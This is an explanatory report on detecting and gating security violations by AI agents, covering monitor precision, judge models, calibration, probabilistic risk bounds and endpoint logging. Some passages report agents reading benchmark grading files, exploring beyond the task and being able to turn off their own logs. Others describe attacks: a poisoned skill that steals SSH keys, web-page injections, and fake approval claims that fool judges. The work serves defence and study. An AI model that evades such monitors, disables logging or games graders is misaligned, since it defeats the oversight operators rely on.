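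Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) provides more direct evidence from an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, each of whom saw one clearly dangerous command among routine permission requests. Only 13.6% refused it. The share fell from about 17% when the command appeared early in a session to about 5% when it followed 50 or more requests. Auto Mode, the company's language-model reviewer, blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers weren't security analysts and weren't working on their own code, so the percentages may not carry over to a SOC, but the decline during a session is what one would expect from Axelsson's argument.

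### Snowflake's 610 flagged sessions

In October 2026, Snowflake published results from running its detector on a fixed set of internal data. Reviewers examined 610 flagged sessions, checking the original request, the agent's actions, the outcome and any evidence of authorisation.

| Reviewers' conclusion | Sessions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed detection | 21 | 3.4% |
| Candidate detection | 2 | 0.3% |
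| More context needed | 26 | 4.3% |
| Authorised engineering or security work | 561 | 92.0% |

Precision in this group was therefore between 3.4% and 8.0%, depending on how many of the unresolved sessions were violations. That is low, but much better than the 0.9% in the invented example. Most false alerts came from legitimate work that resembled an attack, such as security reviews, permission checks and troubleshooting. Snowflake found that neither the type of action nor the model's confidence could replace knowing the context.

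Recall and the false-positive rate can't be calculated from these results, because nobody reports how many violations were in the unflagged sessions or how many sessions were harmless in total. Detectors of very different quality could have produced the same precision. A detector with 95% recall and a 1% false-positive rate would have this precision if about one session in 2,700 contained a violation, and so would one with 35% recall and a 10% false-positive rate if one session in 100 did.

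Snowflake warns against treating the figures as a measure of accuracy in production, and notes that its reviewers used conservative criteria. The report is still valuable because few companies publish what happened to their alerts. It also shows why a team might tolerate low precision. Reviewing 610 sessions to find 21 violations may be worthwhile once, especially if the violations are serious, but less so every day.

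### Combining weak signals

A team can improve precision by combining several signals before it raises an alert. Canale tested ways of doing this in a simulated company with 200 people, 23 services and 415,040 logged events a day. The main measure was the share of attacks each system found with at most ten false positives a day.

| Detector | False positives a day at its own setting | Recall at that setting | Recall within ten false positives a day |
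|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural baselines | 317 | 56% | 7% |
| Isolation forest, which flags unusual hours of activity | 270 | 36% | 3% |
| Sequence model | 14,000 | 58% | 4% |
| Fixed signatures | 4,640 | 73% | 0% |
| Rules tuned to the company | 62 | 60% | 52% |
| Tuned rules and baselines, combined across linked accounts and machines | 19 | 71% | 71% |

The fixed signatures are deterministic, and they performed as badly as anything else within the budget. A signature determines exactly whether a pattern occurred, but a match does not establish that there was an attack, because the same pattern often occurs in harmless work. Axelsson's calculation therefore applies to fixed rules as well as statistical models. The tuned rules performed better because the system had learned which rules fired during harmless activity and suppressed them.

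The combined system keeps a risk score R for each person, device or service. A new signal with weight w changes it to

1 − (1 − R)(1 − w)

Two signals of weight 0.5 raise the risk from zero to 0.5 and then to 0.75, which is above the alert threshold of 0.7. Signals get less weight if their rule fires often. For example, signals from a rule that fires 90 times a day count for a tenth of their original score. The risk halves every six hours. Part of each signal's weight goes to linked entities, such as the owner of a laptop. With the same signals and budget, this sharing raised recall from 62% to 81% for attacks that left evidence in several parts of the company.

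Canale then added a language model that could close alerts before an analyst saw them. It removed 90% of the false positives but also 31–44% of the attacks it received. In the earlier example, that would cut the false alerts from 1,000 to 100 and the true ones from 9.5 to between 5.3 and 6.6. Precision would rise to 5 or 6%, but three or four more violations would be missed.

A fixed policy made the language model less dangerous by sending the highest-risk alerts straight to analysts. The complete system, with Gemini 4 as the final judge, found 61% of attacks with 5.8 false positives a day, and the model removed none of the 25 attacks it was allowed to decide on. In new simulations, recall was 57% and the model removed four attacks. For attack types that Canale had kept out of the tuning, recall was only 17%. This is disappointing, because the main argument for statistical detection is that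 it can catch attacks nobody foresaw.

The simulation had complete logs and no AI agents, so it probably makes detection look easier than it is. When Canale tried the systems on a real login log, the systems found an attack within the budget only once.

### The trade-off between misses and false blocks

Any detector that gives a score has a threshold, and moving it trades false alarms against missed detections. Ray uses the Neyman-Pearson lemma, a classical result in statistics, to find the best possible tradeoff for a gate that relies on a fallible judge.

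Take some invented figures for the sales assistant's emails, where a violation is an email that leaks customer data:

| What the gate can see | Share of violations | Share of harmless emails | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside recipient, file attached | 60% | 2% | 30 |
| Outside recipient, no file | 30% | 18% | 1.7 |
| Inside recipient | 10% | 80% | 0.125 |

The last column is the likelihood ratio, which is how common the evidence is among violations divided by how common it is among harmless emails. According to the lemma, the best rule blocks the emails with the highest ratio first. Blocking only the top row misses 40% of violations and blocks 2% of harmless emails. Blocking the top two rows misses 10% of violations and blocks 20% of harmless emails. To miss exactly 25% of violations, the gate would block the top row and a random half of the second, which would block 11% of harmless emails.

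These points lie on a curve showing the lowest false-block rate that any rule can achieve at each miss rate β with the same information. By Ray's theorem, no rule or combination of judges can get below this curve without more information. For instance, the curve might drop considerably if the gate could also check whether the customer had agreed to receive the file.

A sensible threshold depends on the base rate, although the curve does not. If one email in 10,000 is a leak, only about 0.3% of the emails in the top row are leaks, despite the ratio of 30.

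The right operating point also depends on the consequences of each kind of mistake. *ScopeJudge* (2026) studied judges that check whether security-testing agents stay within their authorised scope. If a judge misses a violation, the agent carries out a forbidden action, while a false alarm sends a legitimate action to a human. The paper therefore recommends two settings, one that keeps recall high at low cost and one that raises recall as far as possible before precision collapses.

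Anthropic's Auto Mode illustrates the trade-off between false alarms and missed dangers. Its quick first stage falsely flagged 8.5% of 10,000 real tool calls and missed 6.6% of 52 dangerous actions taken from real sessions. A second stage reviewed the flagged calls more carefully, which lowered the false-positive rate to 0.4% but raised the miss rate to 17%. With only 52 dangerous actions, one more miss changes the miss rate by about two points. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the judge model had correctly identified the action as dangerous but misclassified it as approved by the user.

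If one tool call in 10,000 were dangerous, about 2% of Auto Mode's blocks would be correct. A false block usually makes the agent retry once, whereas a false alert takes up an analyst's time. A reviewer inside the harness can therefore be useful at much lower precision than an alert in a SOC.

### Ray's test of 23 judges

Ray had 23 judges score 132 instructions from AgentDojo, a prompt injection benchmark. Of these, 97 were ordinary user requests and 35 were attackers' goals. The main measure was AUC, the probability that a judge scores a random violation above a random harmless case. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect judge gets 1.

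The judges' scores ranged from 0.660 to 0.858. Bigger models were not consistently better, and none was clearly better than Gemma-2-9B, a fairly small open model that scored 0.813. But the test was too small to conclude that the judges were equally good. For a typical pair, it could reliably detect only differences of about 0.1 or more.

AUC is also a poor guide to whether a judge is usable at a particular threshold. When Ray set thresholds to miss at most 5% of violations, all 23 judges blocked everything, because there were too few example violations to justify a less strict threshold. At a 10% target, Gemma-2-9B missed about 1% of violations but blocked 78% of the harmless requests.

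These results are weak evidence about judges that read whole traces, because the judges saw only short instructions without the preceding events. A second experiment suggests that context can make a large difference. Ray built 123 pairs that had the same action and text and differed only in whether the instruction came from the user or from untrusted tool output. A model with 7 billion parameters gave the untrusted version a higher risk score in 116 pairs. A related model with 3 billion parameters did so in only 15 and gave both versions equal scores in the rest.

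Attackers can also supply misleading context. When Ray added a short claim that an administrator had already approved the request, the share of violations missed rose by 20 to 60 percentage points for 8 of the 11 judges tested. Results for the other three, including two Claude models, were inconclusive. Canale's language model similarly closed more alerts for real attacks when attackers wrote cover stories into the logs. Anthropic tries to avoid this by showing Auto Mode's judge only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, not the agent's own messages or any tool results. This also removes some useful evidence. For example, the judge can't tell whether the agent found a job number in a database or invented it.

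### When a block changes what happens next

Researchers often score a detector on recorded runs that had no gate to block the agent's actions. This is reasonable if the detector only raises alerts that the agent never sees. If it blocks actions, the agent may respond with actions that are not in the recording.

Ray uses a small example to show why better statistics cannot solve this. Two agents behave identically when nothing blocks them, and a judge gives their actions identical scores. After a block, one agent stops safely, while the other proposes a new violation. A gate needs to intervene more often to keep the second agent safe, but no analysis of the ungated runs can reveal which agent is which, so somebody has to run them with the gate switched on.

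Ray did this with a small agent on AgentDojo, using 949 episodes for each setting:

| Gate | Tool calls blocked | Successful attacks | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 45 (4.7%) | 25.4% |
| 7-billion-parameter judge | 12% | 30 (3.2%) | 24.3% |
| 3-billion-parameter judge | 78% | 4 (0.4%) | 18.0% |

The stricter gate stopped most attacks by blocking most of what the agent tried to do. In the 560 office-work episodes, no attack succeeded even without a gate. The stricter gate still blocked 85% of calls there, and task completion fell from 26.4% to 16.3%.

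A separate run compared the same 389 combinations of task and attack with and without each gate. The strict gate prevented 34 attacks that succeeded without it, but five others succeeded only when it was on. The lighter gate prevented 29, but 22 others succeeded only when it was on, so it may have done little more than change which attacks worked. Some of these differences could be ordinary variation between runs. Still, counting only the attacks that a gate stops would make the lighter gate look far more useful than it was.

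After a refusal, Auto Mode lets the agent continue and tells it to look for a safer method. It hands control back to the user after three refusals in a row or twenty in a session. Anthropic reports that Gusto, a payroll software company, sees a refusal in about 10% of its sessions. This figure is useful for planning, but it does not measure how many refusals were correct or what the agents did afterwards.

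### Sampling

These calculations all assume that the detector examines every session, which many companies do not attempt. LangChain's *State of Agent Engineering*, a survey of 1,340 professionals in late 2025, found that 89% had some way to observe their agents, but only 37.3% evaluated them on live activity. Among those with agents in production, 44.8% did. LangChain sells tools for this work, and the survey covered evaluation of quality as well as security.

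Those who do evaluate live activity may look at only part of it. Hathi's estimate that some systems judge 10 or 20% of actions has a simple consequence. If a system examines a random 10% of actions, it has a 10% chance of examining a violation that consists of one action. For a violation with five actions, the chance of examining at least one is

1 − 0.9⁵ = 41%

At a 20% sampling rate, the two figures are 20% and 67%. These are upper limits on recall because the judge may examine an action and still miss the problem.

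Sampling whole sessions works differently. AWS's *Create online evaluation* describes a service that can evaluate anything from 0.01% to 100% of an agent's sessions, with a default of 10% in its console. The examples in the documentation score helpfulness and success, so a company should not assume that the service is looking for security violations. The same sampling method could serve a security judge, though:

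| Violation | Chance with 10% of actions | Chance with 10% of sessions |
|---|---|---|
| One action | 10% | 10% |
| Five actions, any of which gives it away | 41% | 10% |
| Two actions that look harmful only together | 1% | 10% |

Sampling actions is better for repeated, obvious violations, while sampling sessions is better when the judge has to connect two steps, such as reading a customer file and then uploading a report that contains it.

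Random sampling does not improve precision. If the company in the original example examined 10% of its 100,000 sessions, it would expect about one true alert and 100 false ones. It would do 90% less work but miss more than 90% of the violations. Splunk instead scores everything with a small model, and Auto Mode uses a quick check to decide which actions need a slower one. In both cases the first check needs high recall, because no later step will catch what it misses.

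Random samples are more useful for finding out what a detector misses. Snowflake could estimate its detector's recall by having reviewers examine a random sample of the sessions that the detector did not flag, but the sample might need to be very large. If one session in 10,000 contained a violation and the detector missed them all, a sample of 1,000 unflagged sessions would have only about a 10% chance of including one.

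## Putting a bound on the chance of a violation

The gates described earlier need yes-or-no answers, but a classifier or a language-model judge produces a score. A company can convert the score into an answer with a threshold, for example by treating a message as confidential if it scores 0.5 or more. This throws information away, and several moderate risks that each fall below the threshold can add up to a large one.

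Solko-Breslin and colleagues propose a gate that, before each action, calculates an upper bound on the probability that the action will break the policy, given everything that has happened in the run. It blocks the action if that bound exceeds a set limit. The guarantee is weaker than a spending cap's because the gate can keep the chance of a violation to at most, say, 5%, but can't rule one out.

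### Two messages that pass separately

Suppose an agent is not allowed to call an outside service if the call depends on a message containing confidential company information. One message gives unreleased revenue figures under a project codename, and a classifier assigns it a 0.45 probability of being confidential. A second message asks for a press release based on the figures, and the classifier assigns it a probability of 0.25. The agent then tries to make a call that depends on both messages.

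With a threshold of 0.5 for each message, both pass. But the call breaks the rule if either message is confidential, and the probability of that depends on how the two risks are related:

| Relationship between the risks | Chance that at least one message is confidential |
|---|---|
| The second is confidential only if the first is | 0.45 |
| They are independent | 1 − 0.55 × 0.75 = 0.5875 |
| They are never both confidential | 0.45 + 0.25 = 0.70 |

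If nobody knows the relationship, the gate must use 0.70, so it blocks the call. These messages concern the same figures, so the first row may well be closest to the truth, in which case the block was unnecessary. Such blocks will sometimes happen when the guarantee has to hold for every possible relationship.

The classifier's scores also have to be calibrated, so that about 45% of the messages it scores at 0.45 are actually confidential. When the exact probability is uncertain, the gate accepts a range, such as 0.35 to 0.50.

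### Measuring how often a tool fails

Some of the gate's inputs are error rates, such as how often a redaction tool leaves personal data in a document. An engineer can estimate that rate by running the tool on documents whose personal data is already labeled and counting the failures.

Even if the tool never fails in 300 trials, its true failure rate could be above zero. If the rate were p, the chance of no failures would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when p is 0.99%. The engineer can therefore state, with 95% confidence, that the tool fails less than about 1% of the time. Solko-Breslin and colleagues use the Clopper-Pearson interval, a standard method that gives this answer and also handles cases with failures. One failure in 300 trials would raise the upper limit to about 1.6%.

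The confidence level is a separate source of error. If engineers measured many tools this way, up to one limit in 20 would be too low.

### Carrying the risk along the trace

The gate then needs rules for how each action changes the risk. Solko-Breslin and colleagues write them in Datalog, a language of if-then rules. Under these rules, a copy of a file is sensitive if the original was, and a combined file is sensitive if either part was. A redacted file is sensitive if the original was sensitive and the redaction failed.

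In their example, an agent redacts a.txt, combines the result with b.txt, copies the combined file and sends the copy to an outside supplier. The probability that a.txt is sensitive is 0.9, the probability for b.txt is 0.2, and the redaction tool fails with probability 0.1.

| Step | The new file is sensitive if | Worst case | If all risks are independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redact a.txt | a.txt was sensitive and redaction failed | 0.10 | 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 |
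| Combine with b.txt | Either part is sensitive | 0.10 + 0.20 = 0.30 | 0.09 + 0.20 − 0.018 = 0.272 |
| Copy the result | The combined file is sensitive | 0.30 | 0.272 |

The worst case follows from two facts. Two events cannot happen together more often than the rarer one happens, and the chance that at least one happens cannot exceed the sum of their probabilities. If the company blocks transfers with a risk of 30% or more, a gate based on the worst case stops this transfer, but a gate based on independence lets it through.

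The difference is small here but can be much larger. If an agent runs the same redaction tool twice on the same file, a calculation that assumes independence squares the failure rate, turning 10% into 1%. But the tool will probably miss the same name both times, so the risk is still 10%.

Adding up probabilities step by step can also exaggerate the risk. If b.txt has a 0.2 probability of being sensitive and an agent joins two copies of it, addition gives the result a probability of 0.4. The correct figure is still 0.2, because the result is sensitive only if b.txt was. The exact method avoids this by considering the whole trace at once. It lists every combination of true and false facts, gives probability zero to combinations that contradict the rules, and searches for the assignment of probabilities that matches the measured inputs and makes a violation as likely as possible. This is a linear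 program, a standard type of optimisation problem.

### A faster calculation

The number of combinations doubles with each additional fact. The file example has six facts and 64 combinations, but a trace with 30 facts has more than a billion, far too many to check while an agent waits.

Solko-Breslin and colleagues solve this by tracking only the probability of each fact and of each pair of facts, which comes to 465 numbers for 30 facts. These numbers must satisfy a set of conditions that any real probabilities would satisfy. Within those conditions, the program again searches for the highest possible risk. This is called a semidefinite relaxation.

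Some sets of numbers meet these conditions even though no real probabilities could produce them. The program searches a larger space than the exact method, so its maximum can be too high but never too low. In symbols, if R is the exact worst-case risk, R′ the relaxed one and τ the company's limit, then

R ≤ R′, so R′ ≤ τ implies R ≤ τ.

The faster gate may block actions that the exact gate would allow, but it will never allow an action that the exact gate would block. If the company knows something about the relationships, for instance that two detectors fail independently, it can use this to get a tighter bound.

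### Benchmark results

The tests used 197 traces of shell commands from Intercode and 377 agent traces from ATBench. The gate had to identify traces whose risk exceeded a limit. With a limit of 0.5, the results were:

| Method | Intercode recall | Intercode precision | ATBench recall | ATBench precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relaxed worst-case bound | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Praline, an earlier worst-case method | 100% | 97.9% | 100% | 100% |
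| Simulation assuming independence | 70.2% | 100% | 91.9% | 100% |
| Separate threshold for each input | 70.2% | 100% | 95.0% | 100% |

The relaxed method averaged 0.2 to 0.3 seconds per trace on Intercode and ATBench, where Praline averaged 1.0 and 7.2 seconds respectively. On a third benchmark, about leaks in cryptographic software, the relaxed method was as accurate as Praline but slower, taking 1.9 seconds compared with Praline's 0.3.

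These figures measure how well each method reproduces the exact calculation, not how many leaks the gate would prevent. The researchers generated the input probabilities at random, and a "violation" in the table means a trace whose exact worst-case risk was above the limit. The relaxed method matches the exact calculation very well, at least on short traces. The researchers left out any trace with more than 12 input facts and rules because the exact calculation would have taken too long.

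The comparison also makes the independence assumption look worse than it is. The simulation picked a random value from each input's range, while the exact method could use the highest. When the researchers gave the simulation the highest values too, its recall on Intercode rose from 70.2% to 83.0% with a limit of 0.5, and from 60.0% to 95.8% with a limit of 0.2. Much of the gap seems to come from the choice of inputs.

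Assuming independence can also cause too many blocks. When the researchers specified that all the input files tended to be sensitive together, precision under the independence assumption fell to 60.6% in the simulation, with a limit of 0.2. The relaxed method, which could use this information, reached 98.2%.

### How the bound wears out

Small risks accumulate over a long run. Suppose an agent uses the redaction tool with the 1% limit on 50 different documents and sends each one out. If the failures could all fall on different runs, the chance that a run includes at least one is up to

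50 × 0.99% ≈ 50%.

Even if the failures were independent, the chance of a violation could be as high as 39%. After 101 documents, the worst-case sum exceeds 100%, so the bound no longer rules out any probability.

More testing can lower the bound, but the number of trials needed grows quickly. To keep the total chance of a violation over 50 calls below 5%, the company needs a bound of 0.1% per call, which takes about 3,000 trials without a failure. With one failure, it would take more than 4,700.

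Solko-Breslin and colleagues acknowledge that their bound can approach 100% on long runs that merge many inputs, even when each input's risk is small. They attribute this to assuming nothing about how the risks are related, so a better algorithm would not fix the problem. Dantas and colleagues similarly conclude from their survey that guarantees from runtime monitoring cover only single steps or short sequences. A company can slow the bound's growth by sending fewer documents through the uncertain check, for example by letting an exact rule clear those addressed to approved recipients.

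### Conformal calibration

A company can choose the threshold to achieve a stated error rate, instead of measuring the error rate at a fixed threshold. Conformal calibration does this without assuming that the judge's scores follow a particular distribution. Ray uses it to limit the share of violations that a gate misses.

The company collects n known violations and has the judge score them. To miss at most a share δ of future violations, it sorts the scores from lowest to highest and uses the score at position (n + 1)δ, rounded down, as the threshold. The gate blocks every action that scores at or above the threshold.

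With 99 known violations and a target of 5%, the threshold is the fifth-lowest score. If a new violation is like the others, it is equally likely to land in any of the 100 positions among them. The gate misses it only if it lands in one of the five positions below the threshold, a 5% chance.

With 17 known violations, the position is 18 × 0.05 = 0.9, which rounds down to zero. Even the lowest score is too high a threshold, because a new violation has a 1 in 18 chance (5.6%) of falling below it. The method can therefore certify only a rule that blocks everything. All of Ray's judges blocked everything at the 5% target because each half of the data contained only 17 or 18 violations.

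Ray tested the judges at four targets, making 92 combinations. In 24 of them, the gate blocked everything. In another 42, the measured miss rate met the target, but the data were too limited to rule out a true rate above it. In the remaining 26, the upper limit on the miss rate also met the target.

Runs with several steps need more data. To keep the risk of an unsafe run below δ over H steps, Ray's basic method sets a target of δ/H for each step. For a 5% risk over 50 steps, the target is 0.1% per step, and the method needs at least 999 known violations to meet it without blocking everything.

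Ray also describes a version that calibrates on whole runs and avoids dividing by H. A 5% target requires at least 19 calibration runs, which must resemble the runs the gate will handle in use. The guarantee limits the share of all runs that are unsafe, so if only one run in 10,000 contains a violation, a gate that blocks nothing already meets the 5% target. A security team would have to set a far lower target, which again requires far more runs.

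A certificate can also hide failures in a small group of cases. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (Rahman, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) applied conformal calibration to the individual fields of a tool call, such as the recipient and body of an email. Destination fields, such as a recipient or bank account, made up about 12% of the fields in its main data. If the company limits violations to 1% of all fields, every violation could still be in a destination field, which would make the rate for those fields about 8%. On the InjecAgent benchmark, a gate with an overall limit of 10% allowed violations in only 2.9% of fields, but these included every destination field that the attackers had targeted.

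Calibrating each kind of field separately solves this if there are enough examples of each. For credentials, Rahman and colleagues had about 91 examples across six models. Supporting a 1% limit with 95% confidence takes about 300, as in the redaction case, so their data could support a limit of only about 3%. With separate calibration and changed test conditions, no attack succeeded, but the gate blocked or altered 30.6% of harmless fields.

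Some targets are out of reach for any calibration method unless the system refuses a large share of cases. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, calculates the minimum. Let μ be the system's error rate and α the target for the answers it gives. Even if every refusal removed an error, it would have to refuse at least

(μ − α) / (1 − α)

of all cases. One 72-billion-parameter model had an error rate of 24% when extracting names from news text, a task similar to finding personal data. To reach 10%, it would have to refuse at least 15.6% of cases, and more if it could not tell which of its answers were wrong.

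### Warnings before a violation

The methods so far judge the action the agent is about to take. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) tries to predict violations several steps earlier.

ProbGuard describes each moment of a run by a few yes-or-no facts, such as "the stove is on" and "the agent is in the kitchen". Each combination of facts is a state. ProbGuard counts how often one state follows another in past runs and turns the counts into probabilities, giving a small probability to possible transitions that don't appear in those runs. The result is a Markov chain, a model in which the probability of the next state depends only on the present one.

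The chance of staying safe from state s is then an average over the possible next states:

safe(s) = Σ P(s → s′) × safe(s′)

In an invented example, the sales assistant reads customer records, then finishes safely in 95% of runs and connects to an outside website in the other 5%. Once connected, it finishes safely 60% of the time and uploads the records 40% of the time.

- After reading the records, its chance of staying safe is 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.60 = 0.98.
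- After connecting to the website, its chance is 0.60.

A monitor with a threshold of 0.9 would stay silent at first and raise an alert at the connection, before any upload.

Wang and colleagues tested ProbGuard on simulated driving and household tasks, not on security operations. The driving software did not use a language model. With a threshold of 0.3, ProbGuard warned of every violation in seven scenarios and raised no false alarms on safe drives. The warnings came up to 15.84 seconds before the violation, but less than a second before it in three scenarios. Higher thresholds gave earlier warnings, but the false-alarm rate was 75% at a threshold of 0.5 and 100% at 0.7.

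The household tasks used a small language model, and the response to an alert mattered as much as the threshold:

| Response to an alert | Threshold | Unsafe behaviour | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | – | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Stop the agent | 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Stop the agent | 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Warn the agent and let it continue | 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% |

A theorem guarantees that ProbGuard's estimates will be close to the true probabilities if it learns from enough runs. Wang and colleagues calculate that keeping the error to at most 0.1 with 95% confidence requires between 185 and 1,016 runs for driving and between 530 and 100,000 for household tasks. They used 30 runs for each, so the monitors they tested did not have this guarantee. The results are still evidence that the method can be useful.

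Rare violations would make learning harder. The household agent behaved unsafely about 40% of the time, so 30 runs contained plenty of examples. If one run in 10,000 leaks customer data, 30 runs will almost certainly contain none, and the monitor's estimate of the risk will come mostly from its allowance for unseen transitions.

The choice of which facts to include in the state matters too. If the state records that the assistant is writing to an outside address but not that it read customer records ten steps earlier, a dangerous email and a harmless one look the same. The theorem does not cover this mistake, because it concerns only how accurately ProbGuard estimates the probabilities for the states it has.

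### When use differs from testing

All these methods assume that errors in use will resemble errors in testing. Conformal calibration formally requires exchangeability, meaning that shuffling the test cases together with later ones would not change their joint probability. The redaction tool's trials assume that future documents will be like the test documents, and ProbGuard assumes that future runs will be like past ones.

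In Kotte's experiments, when calibration and test cases came from the same dataset, the best-performing method missed its target in only one of 409 certified settings. When Kotte calibrated on one dataset and tested on another, the system missed its target in 14 of 16 tests. These tests were severe because the models made errors on at least 40% of the new cases and the target was 10%. But a security team might not notice at first that its agent had moved to harder work.

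Adjusting the threshold as results came in did not help, and the monitor still missed its target in 14 of 16 cases. A monitor that was given the right answer every time, even when it had withheld the model's answer, missed the target in none. Kotte proves that a system that receives results only for the answers it releases cannot guarantee its error rate under arbitrary change, unless it releases nothing. Gates have the same problem, because a blocked action never happens, so nobody learns whether it would have done harm. A company that wants to recalibrate a gate therefore needs people to review some of the blocked actions.

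An attacker is worse than ordinary change because an error rate is an average over test cases, and an attacker can choose the cases where the tool fails. A redaction tool may miss 1% of phone numbers in ordinary documents but every phone number written out in words. An attacker who discovers this will write every number in words, and the tool will miss 100% of them.

Rahman and colleagues observed this in their tests. A gate calibrated on attacks whose text appeared word for word in the tool call had a violation limit of 2%. When the attacks no longer left matching text, the violation rate with a fixed threshold averaged 4.8% and reached 60% in the worst case. Recalibrating on the new attacks cut the rate to 0.04%, but the gate then interfered with 84% of harmless fields. Recalibration also required labelled examples of the new attack, which a company gets only after somebody has noticed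 the attack.

Ray calculates how much an attacker can weaken a certificate. If altering the text that the judge sees can raise the miss rate by at most η at any threshold, the risk of an unsafe run over H steps is at most

δ + Hη

or 100%, whichever is lower. False claims of administrator approval raised most judges' miss rates by at least 20 percentage points. With η at 20 points, a 5% certificate for a single step becomes 25%, and over five steps the bound reaches 100%. A spending cap is unaffected, because it doesn't consult a judge.

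A company could compensate by calibrating to a stricter target, δ/H − η. But it would need an upper bound on η that covers every change an attacker might make, and testing attacks gives only a lower bound on the worst-case η. If η is larger than δ/H, the method again blocks everything.

Solko-Breslin and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that the attacker cannot influence when the tools fail, though the attacker may know the policy and every tool's failure rate. They suggest that this assumption could hold if the tools receive only trusted input or can withstand manipulation, but they leave testing it to others. The assumption is plausible for a tool that redacts reports written by the company's own staff, but much less so for the sales assistant if customers can edit the notes in their own records.

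## Recording agents on laptops and other edge devices

Gates and detectors both depend on a record of what the agent does. On a laptop, that record can come from the harness, from the operating system's kernel, or from a network gateway that the laptop's traffic passes through. The kernel is the core of the operating system, the part that carries out programs' system calls. (It has nothing to do with the GPU programs of the same name.)

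### One command in three records

*AgentSpy* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that checks a bibliography for invented references. The agent has a "skill", a folder of instructions and scripts for this job. An attacker has added a line to the skill telling the agent to run a script called sync_cache.sh before it reports. The script uploads the user's private SSH keys, which give access to other machines, and then runs the real check, so the task ends normally.

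If the gateway does not decrypt traffic, the three records look like this:

| | Harness log | Kernel record | Network gateway |
|---|---|---|---|
| The command | The agent ran sync_cache.sh, and it succeeded | A shell ran the script, which started curl, a program for transferring data | Nothing |
| The keys | Nothing | curl opened a private key | Nothing |
| The upload | Nothing | curl connected to an outside server | An encrypted connection to that server, with its time and size |
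| The reason | The user's request and the added instruction | Nothing | Nothing |

The kernel record is strong evidence of a leak, although it does not include the uploaded data. It identifies the server only by its IP address, so AgentSpy gets the server's name from a separate log of network traffic. Only the harness log can show why the agent ran the script.

The gateway records the least detail, and it records nothing when an agent deletes a local folder. But it is a separate machine, so an agent that has taken over the laptop cannot simply delete the gateway's records.

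### How much a harness log contains

The contents of a harness log can depend heavily on its settings. According to Anthropic's documentation, its coding agent, Claude Code, sends no log to the systems of the company using it until somebody enables logging, and the log omits prompts and tool arguments by default. If the company includes the arguments, the log cuts each value to 512 characters and the whole set to about 4,000, so it may contain only the beginning of a script that the agent wrote. Another setting saves complete requests and responses to files on the laptop.

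Settings in a code repository can also turn off the log, unless an administrator has locked them centrally. An agent that can edit those settings could therefore turn off logging for later sessions.

Cowork, another Anthropic agent, has similar defaults. According to Anthropic's *Monitor Claude Cowork activity with OpenTelemetry*, Cowork exports nothing until an administrator enters a destination, and then sends mostly metadata, such as tool names and times.

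Faults can also leave gaps in the logs. Elastic describes a logger for the coding tool Cursor that runs as a hook, a small program that Cursor starts when certain events occur. If the hook crashes, Cursor carries out the action anyway by default, so a bug in the logger loses a log line but doesn't interrupt an engineer's work. For hooks that have to block actions, a company can set Cursor to stop the action if the hook crashes.

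### From one logged action to many processes

Even a full harness log has only one entry for each tool call. Sysdig, a vendor, reports about seven processes for every logged action, but Help Net Security's article on the figure gives no sample size or description of the tasks.

Bühler and colleagues found that the number of network connections per logged action varied widely within a single run. One action, a few lines of code that looked up seven titles, made 35 connections to Crossref, a database of publications. Another action ran a script meant to search Google Scholar, but the kernel record shows that the script never contacted any server, because a component was missing.

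Loris Degioanni, Sysdig's chief technology officer, told Help Net Security that a mismatch between an agent's report and its actions is itself a detection. This works well for the stolen keys. But if every logged action starts several processes, most of the activity missing from the harness log will be harmless, and alerting on each unlisted process would bring back false alarms.

In a larger test, Bühler and colleagues ran Codex with three models on 77 tasks, three times each. They reviewed the 88 combinations of task and model in which all three runs passed the task's tests. In 16 of these (18%), the agent had done something unrelated to the task, such as exploring the machine or using an irrelevant web service. In six, it had read the files the benchmark used to grade its work.

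These results are good evidence that a passed test doesn't show how an agent reached its answer. They don't measure how much a harness log misses, because the comparison was with the tests, not with the log. The harness log also contained at least some of the unrelated activity, including a web search that the agent ran as an ordinary command.

A kernel-level monitor can also observe every relevant action and still raise no alert. In a test of malicious skills, the agent carried out the injected behaviour in 18 of 25 runs, and fixed rules on system calls caught 14 of those 18. In the other four, the agent changed the settings of Git, a version-control program, so that a later upload could go to an attacker. The change broke no rule because it stayed inside the agent's permitted folder and used no network. The rules raised no alerts in the 32 runs without injected behaviour.

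Kernel records do not show an agent's purpose. Justin D'Souza, chief executive of Asymptote Labs, says in Help Net Security's *Agent Beacon* (2026) that existing endpoint tools do not capture what an agent is trying to do or how its actions fit the user's task. His company makes a logger intended to record this information. *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (2026), a proposed specification for controlling agents, treats kernel-level controls as a backstop. These controls can enforce fixed bans on files or addresses, but they cannot determine whether an action matches the user's intent.

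### AgentSight

An investigator therefore needs to connect the system calls with the prompts behind them. Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *AgentSight*, do this without changing the agent's software. They use eBPF, a Linux feature that lets an administrator load small programs into the kernel, which checks them first and runs them whenever a chosen event occurs. AgentSight works in four steps:

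1. It attaches a probe to the encryption library, the code that a program uses to encrypt its network traffic. The probe copies each prompt just before encryption and each response from the model just after decryption.
2. It traces system calls that start programs, open files or make connections. A filter in the kernel keeps only the events from the agent's process and its descendants.
3. It joins the two streams by matching each system call with the response that probably led to it.
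4. A second language model reads the joined trace and looks for problems.

AgentSight uses three clues to link a response to system calls. The process making the call descends from the agent, the call falls within a window of 100 to 500 milliseconds after the response, and an argument in the call, such as a file name, also appears in the response.

These clues can point to the wrong response. Suppose an agent works on two subtasks at once and receives two responses within 100 milliseconds, both of which specify a change to config.json. A write to config.json 200 milliseconds later would match either response in ancestry, timing and file name. Zheng and colleagues write that the clues "definitively establish causal relationships", but elsewhere they call the matching heuristic, which is more accurate.

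In one test, an agent followed hidden instructions on a web page and sent a list of the computer's user accounts to an outside server. AgentSight recorded 521 events and merged them into 37, and the second model recognised the attack. AgentSight slowed the agent by an average of 2.9% across three coding tasks, each run three times. The paper does not report how often the join is wrong.

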